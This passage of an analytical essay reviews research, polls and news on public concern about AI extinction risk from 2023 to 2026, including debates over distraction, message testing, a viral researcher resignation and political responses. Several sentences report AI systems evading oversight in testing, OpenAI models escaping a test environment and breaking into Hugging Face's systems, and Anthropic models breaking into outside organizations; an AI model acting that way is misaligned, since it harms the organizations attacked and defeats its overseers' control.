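The before-and-after design is a bigger problem. No group read something unrelated, so we can't tell how much answers would have changed anyway. People who have just read an article about AI destroying humanity can guess why someone is asking them the same questions again. The Observatory measured only immediate effects, and it was partly evaluating its own director's article. The results are good evidence that American readers don't reject the idea out of hand, but they can't show that reading about it changes anyone's mind for as long as a month.

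### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some people who accept that the public will listen still think extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. They object that attention to a speculative catastrophe distracts from the people AI is already hurting. An early version of this objection appeared in the open thread, where one participant called Yudkowsky's fear of runaway intelligence "an ungrounded distraction", arguing that Yudkowsky had no coherent theory of how an algorithm could come to have its own goals. Someone replied that the group testing GPT-4 for OpenAI was already checking for related abilities, such as gaining resources and evading human oversight. The critic answered that these were ordinary dangers of unpredictable tools, like those of self-driving cars, and didn't require a machine with its own goals.

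More prominent institutions have made the objection too. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A House of Lords committee similarly said that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from matters such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also objects that wealthy countries can worry about future suffering while ignoring the harm AI does in poorer ones.

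*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept after Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid answering for known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the warnings returned. On this view, public anger is limited, and the people with most to lose from it are directing it towards a danger nobody can yet inspect.

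Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

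The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance after accounting for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen.

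One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment instead found a small, statistically insignificant rise. The impact ratings are hard to interpret anyway, because participants thought existential and present harms would have roughly equal impact, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction.

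The paper's title is stronger than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than years of coverage. They could rate every risk as very worrying, whereas legislators and foundations have to choose where to spend limited time and money. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test those choices, and Lennard's complaint is largely about that kind of power. The experiments do count against the simpler claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

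An Effective Altruism Forum writer tried to fill some of the gap by looking at new policies, search interest, funding and the following of AI ethics advocates, and found none of this evidence conclusive on its own. The writer eventually decided that the dispute wasn't worth having. Whether people regard any attention to extinction risk as a distraction depends on whether they think extinction is a real possibility. Agreement about the size of the risk would settle most of the argument, but a survey of newspaper readers can't produce that agreement.

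### Whether extinction moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people who believe warnings about AI extinction usually do nothing about them. About 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few search for the subject online and no mass movement has formed. The researchers attribute this inaction to the human habits of avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and ignoring things unconnected with personal experience. They concede that nobody has shown directly that these habits explain the response to AI.

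The message test is more useful than the psychology. In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and each person chose 15 times, each time from four messages picked at random. Unlike the ratings in Zurich, this method forces people to choose between messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

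The extinction theme came last, but some theme had to, so the result doesn't show that it had no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and poor wording could have done the same to extinction. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and clicking an answer in a survey takes less effort than calling Congress.

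Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say openly that they are looking for a campaign strategy. They take the danger of extinction seriously and hope that anger about jobs and children will produce safety testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls for chatbots.

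Soares would probably call this plan fishy, because it has people campaign on one worry to address another. His evidence comes mostly from officials, security experts and well-connected acquaintances, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on the general public, so both could be right about their own audiences. Focus groups also showed a weakness in the winning theme that the scores don't measure. People cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely thought of it as a political matter and often felt that retraining was up to them.

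## Coverage and politics from late March 2023 to December 2026

Wasil's forecast looked right for about two months, then looked doubtful for about the next two years. In 2026, AI extinction risk got more attention than it had at any point in 2023.

### Spring 2023

Within a week of Wasil's post, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was not nearly enough and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. According to *Widening Overton Window*, a Fox News reporter then asked at a White House press conference what the president was doing about existential risk from AI.

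In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, where Wasil now worked, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

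The heads of three leading AI companies signed that statement, which used the word "extinction". This made up for a weakness in Wasil's list, which had relied on what Altman wrote before he ran an AI company.

### The quieter years

The attention didn't last. Noah Wilson, who wanted to build a mass movement for AI safety, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025 that existential risk had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations". He recalled that when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and soon took him back, the media covered it mainly as a corporate drama. Wilson hadn't counted articles, though, and as a campaigner who wanted more coverage, he was probably inclined to see too little.

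Polls give his impression some support. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure fell to 37% in March 2025 and rose to 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had a similar margin, the nine-point fall is too large to be sampling error alone.

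Governments also changed their tone. The first international summit on the subject, held in Britain in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. By February 2025, when France hosted its own, the name was the AI Action Summit, and Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an example of the pro-acceleration policy they expect as long as the public isn't mobilized and the technology lobby is powerful.

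People inside the AI companies kept warning, but to smaller audiences. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In May 2026, Soares told a New York Times journalist that he was baffled that more reporters weren't writing about the threat. The journalist didn't write about it then either, because the subject had seemed premature at best and like scaremongering at worst, according to an article republished as The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Three years earlier, Wasil had pointed to the New York Times to reassure readers who felt much the same reluctance.

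### The summer and autumn of 2026

The journalist reconsidered that summer, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic admitted that its own models had broken into three outside organizations.

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. By contrast, the best-known signatories of the 2023 letter, which asked the companies to stop, had been outsiders.

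On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days, at least sixteen times as many as Leike's. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the count at over 150 million by 10 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so we can't tell from these figures how many people read or believed it.

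Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his reply made the warning vastly more explosive. Coxon was a junior employee who was leaving, whereas Hubinger was staying, and his own team worked on the problem he said nobody had solved.

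Politicians reacted within about two days. Soares had described Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as treating AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, but Cruz now called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* also reports reactions from Chris Murphy and Ted Lieu, the two members of Congress mentioned in a comment on Wasil's post. Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, renewed his call for an AI kill switch.

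Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, December 2026).

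The White House was less receptive. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted some company leaders' calls for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Cruz's remark is good evidence that a conservative senator can now call AI frightening without embarrassment, but it didn't commit him to anything like the Sanders bill.

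### How many people think of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has measured unprompted awareness since December 2022. It asks Americans for three possible causes of human extinction, as in its message test, and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware. Each survey has about 300 participants.

| Survey | Named AI | Change, in points | Margin of error on the change |
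|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The latest figure comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which was online by 30 August 2026, so Coxon's post did not affect the figure.

The standard error of a share *p* among 300 people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300), which is 2.5 points for 24% and 2.7 points for 34%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.7²), or 3.7 points, so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 7.2 points. The last rise, from 24% to 34%, could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The rise over the whole period, 27 points with a margin of about 6, is far too large to be chance.

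The Observatory also believes the curve is steepening, which is less certain. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by about 1.25 points a month after that, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

All of these margins assume random samples, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people volunteer for paid studies. These volunteers may well follow technology more closely than the average American. If so, every figure in the table is too high, although the trend could still be right. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) showed a more representative sample a list of possible causes of extinction and let people pick up to three. Only 16% picked robots or AI, fewer than picked an asteroid. The list may have lowered that figure by reminding people of asteroids.

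Polls that name the danger get much higher numbers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is more than twice the Observatory's latest figure, mainly because the question is much easier to say yes to. Respondents only have to react to an idea the pollster supplies, and they can be concerned about AI even if they are more concerned about nuclear war and two other things. The 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and, as with the Monmouth poll, respondents can be concerned about the danger without expecting it to happen.

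The uproar over Coxon can't be the main reason for the gap, even though Quinnipiac's interviews came after it. Back in October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults in a Yahoo News/YouGov survey thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Two months later, only 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted.

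Even the prompted polls give different results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI extinction likely but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. The high numbers are encouraging for Wasil's nervous speaker, since they suggest that most listeners will take the worry seriously once somebody raises it. A politician deciding what to campaign on would have had more reason to look at the 6%.

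The worry has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. Some LessWrong users had feared in 2023 that the debate would split into two camps. That split seems to have begun among voters, even as senators from both parties were voicing alarm.

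### Why it happened in 2026

More eminent people than Coxon had been saying similar things for years, so his argument can't explain the reaction by itself.

One explanation is that AI systems had just done something alarming. Forlini thinks the Hugging Face hack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue, because the AI did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The hack changed the mind of at least one New York Times journalist. The Observatory's author also suspects that the "rogue AI summer" and faster AI progress raised awareness. That would fit the timing, but the previous survey was in December, so much of the increase could have come before the hack.

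Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google. Several pollsters found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies over their electricity bills were probably more willing to believe that the companies were reckless.

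This explains the hostile mood better than it explains the fear of extinction, because a high electricity bill doesn't give people a reason to think AI will kill them. The party figures also count against it, since opposition to data centres crossed party lines but conservatives were no more worried about extinction than they had been in 2023. Conservatives had presumably heard about the hacks too, so the incidents can't be the whole explanation either. Loyalty to a president who opposes slowing down may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, but that is a guess.

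Lichtenberg's other suggestion is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. The trigger can be nearly arbitrary, such as which accounts share a post first. This would help explain why Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February warning that "the world is in peril", got only about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his being right.

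A cascade that began with Coxon can't explain the awareness the Observatory had already measured in August. Luck may also have mattered less than the comparison with earlier resignations implies. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the sentence he quotes, Leike complains about a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Soares would expect the blunter message to spread further. Hubinger also confirmed Coxon's message from inside the company, which no one did for Leike.

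The explanations are compatible, since the hacks and the data centres could have made people receptive and repetition could then have increased their worry. If repetition was the main cause, worry should fall once people find something else to talk about. The polls from September and early October came too soon to show whether it has.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Lennard suspects that executives use extinction to avoid questions about present harms, and others suspect a commercial motive. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

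Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. He reasons that investors who pay enormous sums for AI companies need to believe the technology is enormously powerful, and that a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to handle routine office work too. He doesn't deny that the risks may be real.

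In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball blames the industry for the extinction story. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, so journalists assume the builders know best. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

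Coxon had denied in his post that it was a marketing stunt, and Forlini notes that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. That answers the charge of greed well, but Serazio's argument is about the effect of the warnings, not the motives behind them. A better reply to Serazio is that the warnings seem to be failing as advertising to the public. Axios describes the companies as panicking about how much people dislike AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls don't settle the matter, because warnings that frighten voters could still impress investors.

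Ball's own examples count against his claim that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. The companies may have amplified the idea, but they didn't invent it. His complaint about deference is stronger, because building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Forlini, who is far more sympathetic to Coxon, makes the related complaint that Coxon published no documents, described no specific incidents and proposed no legislation. Readers who wanted to judge the danger for themselves therefore had little to rely on except his word and Hubinger's.
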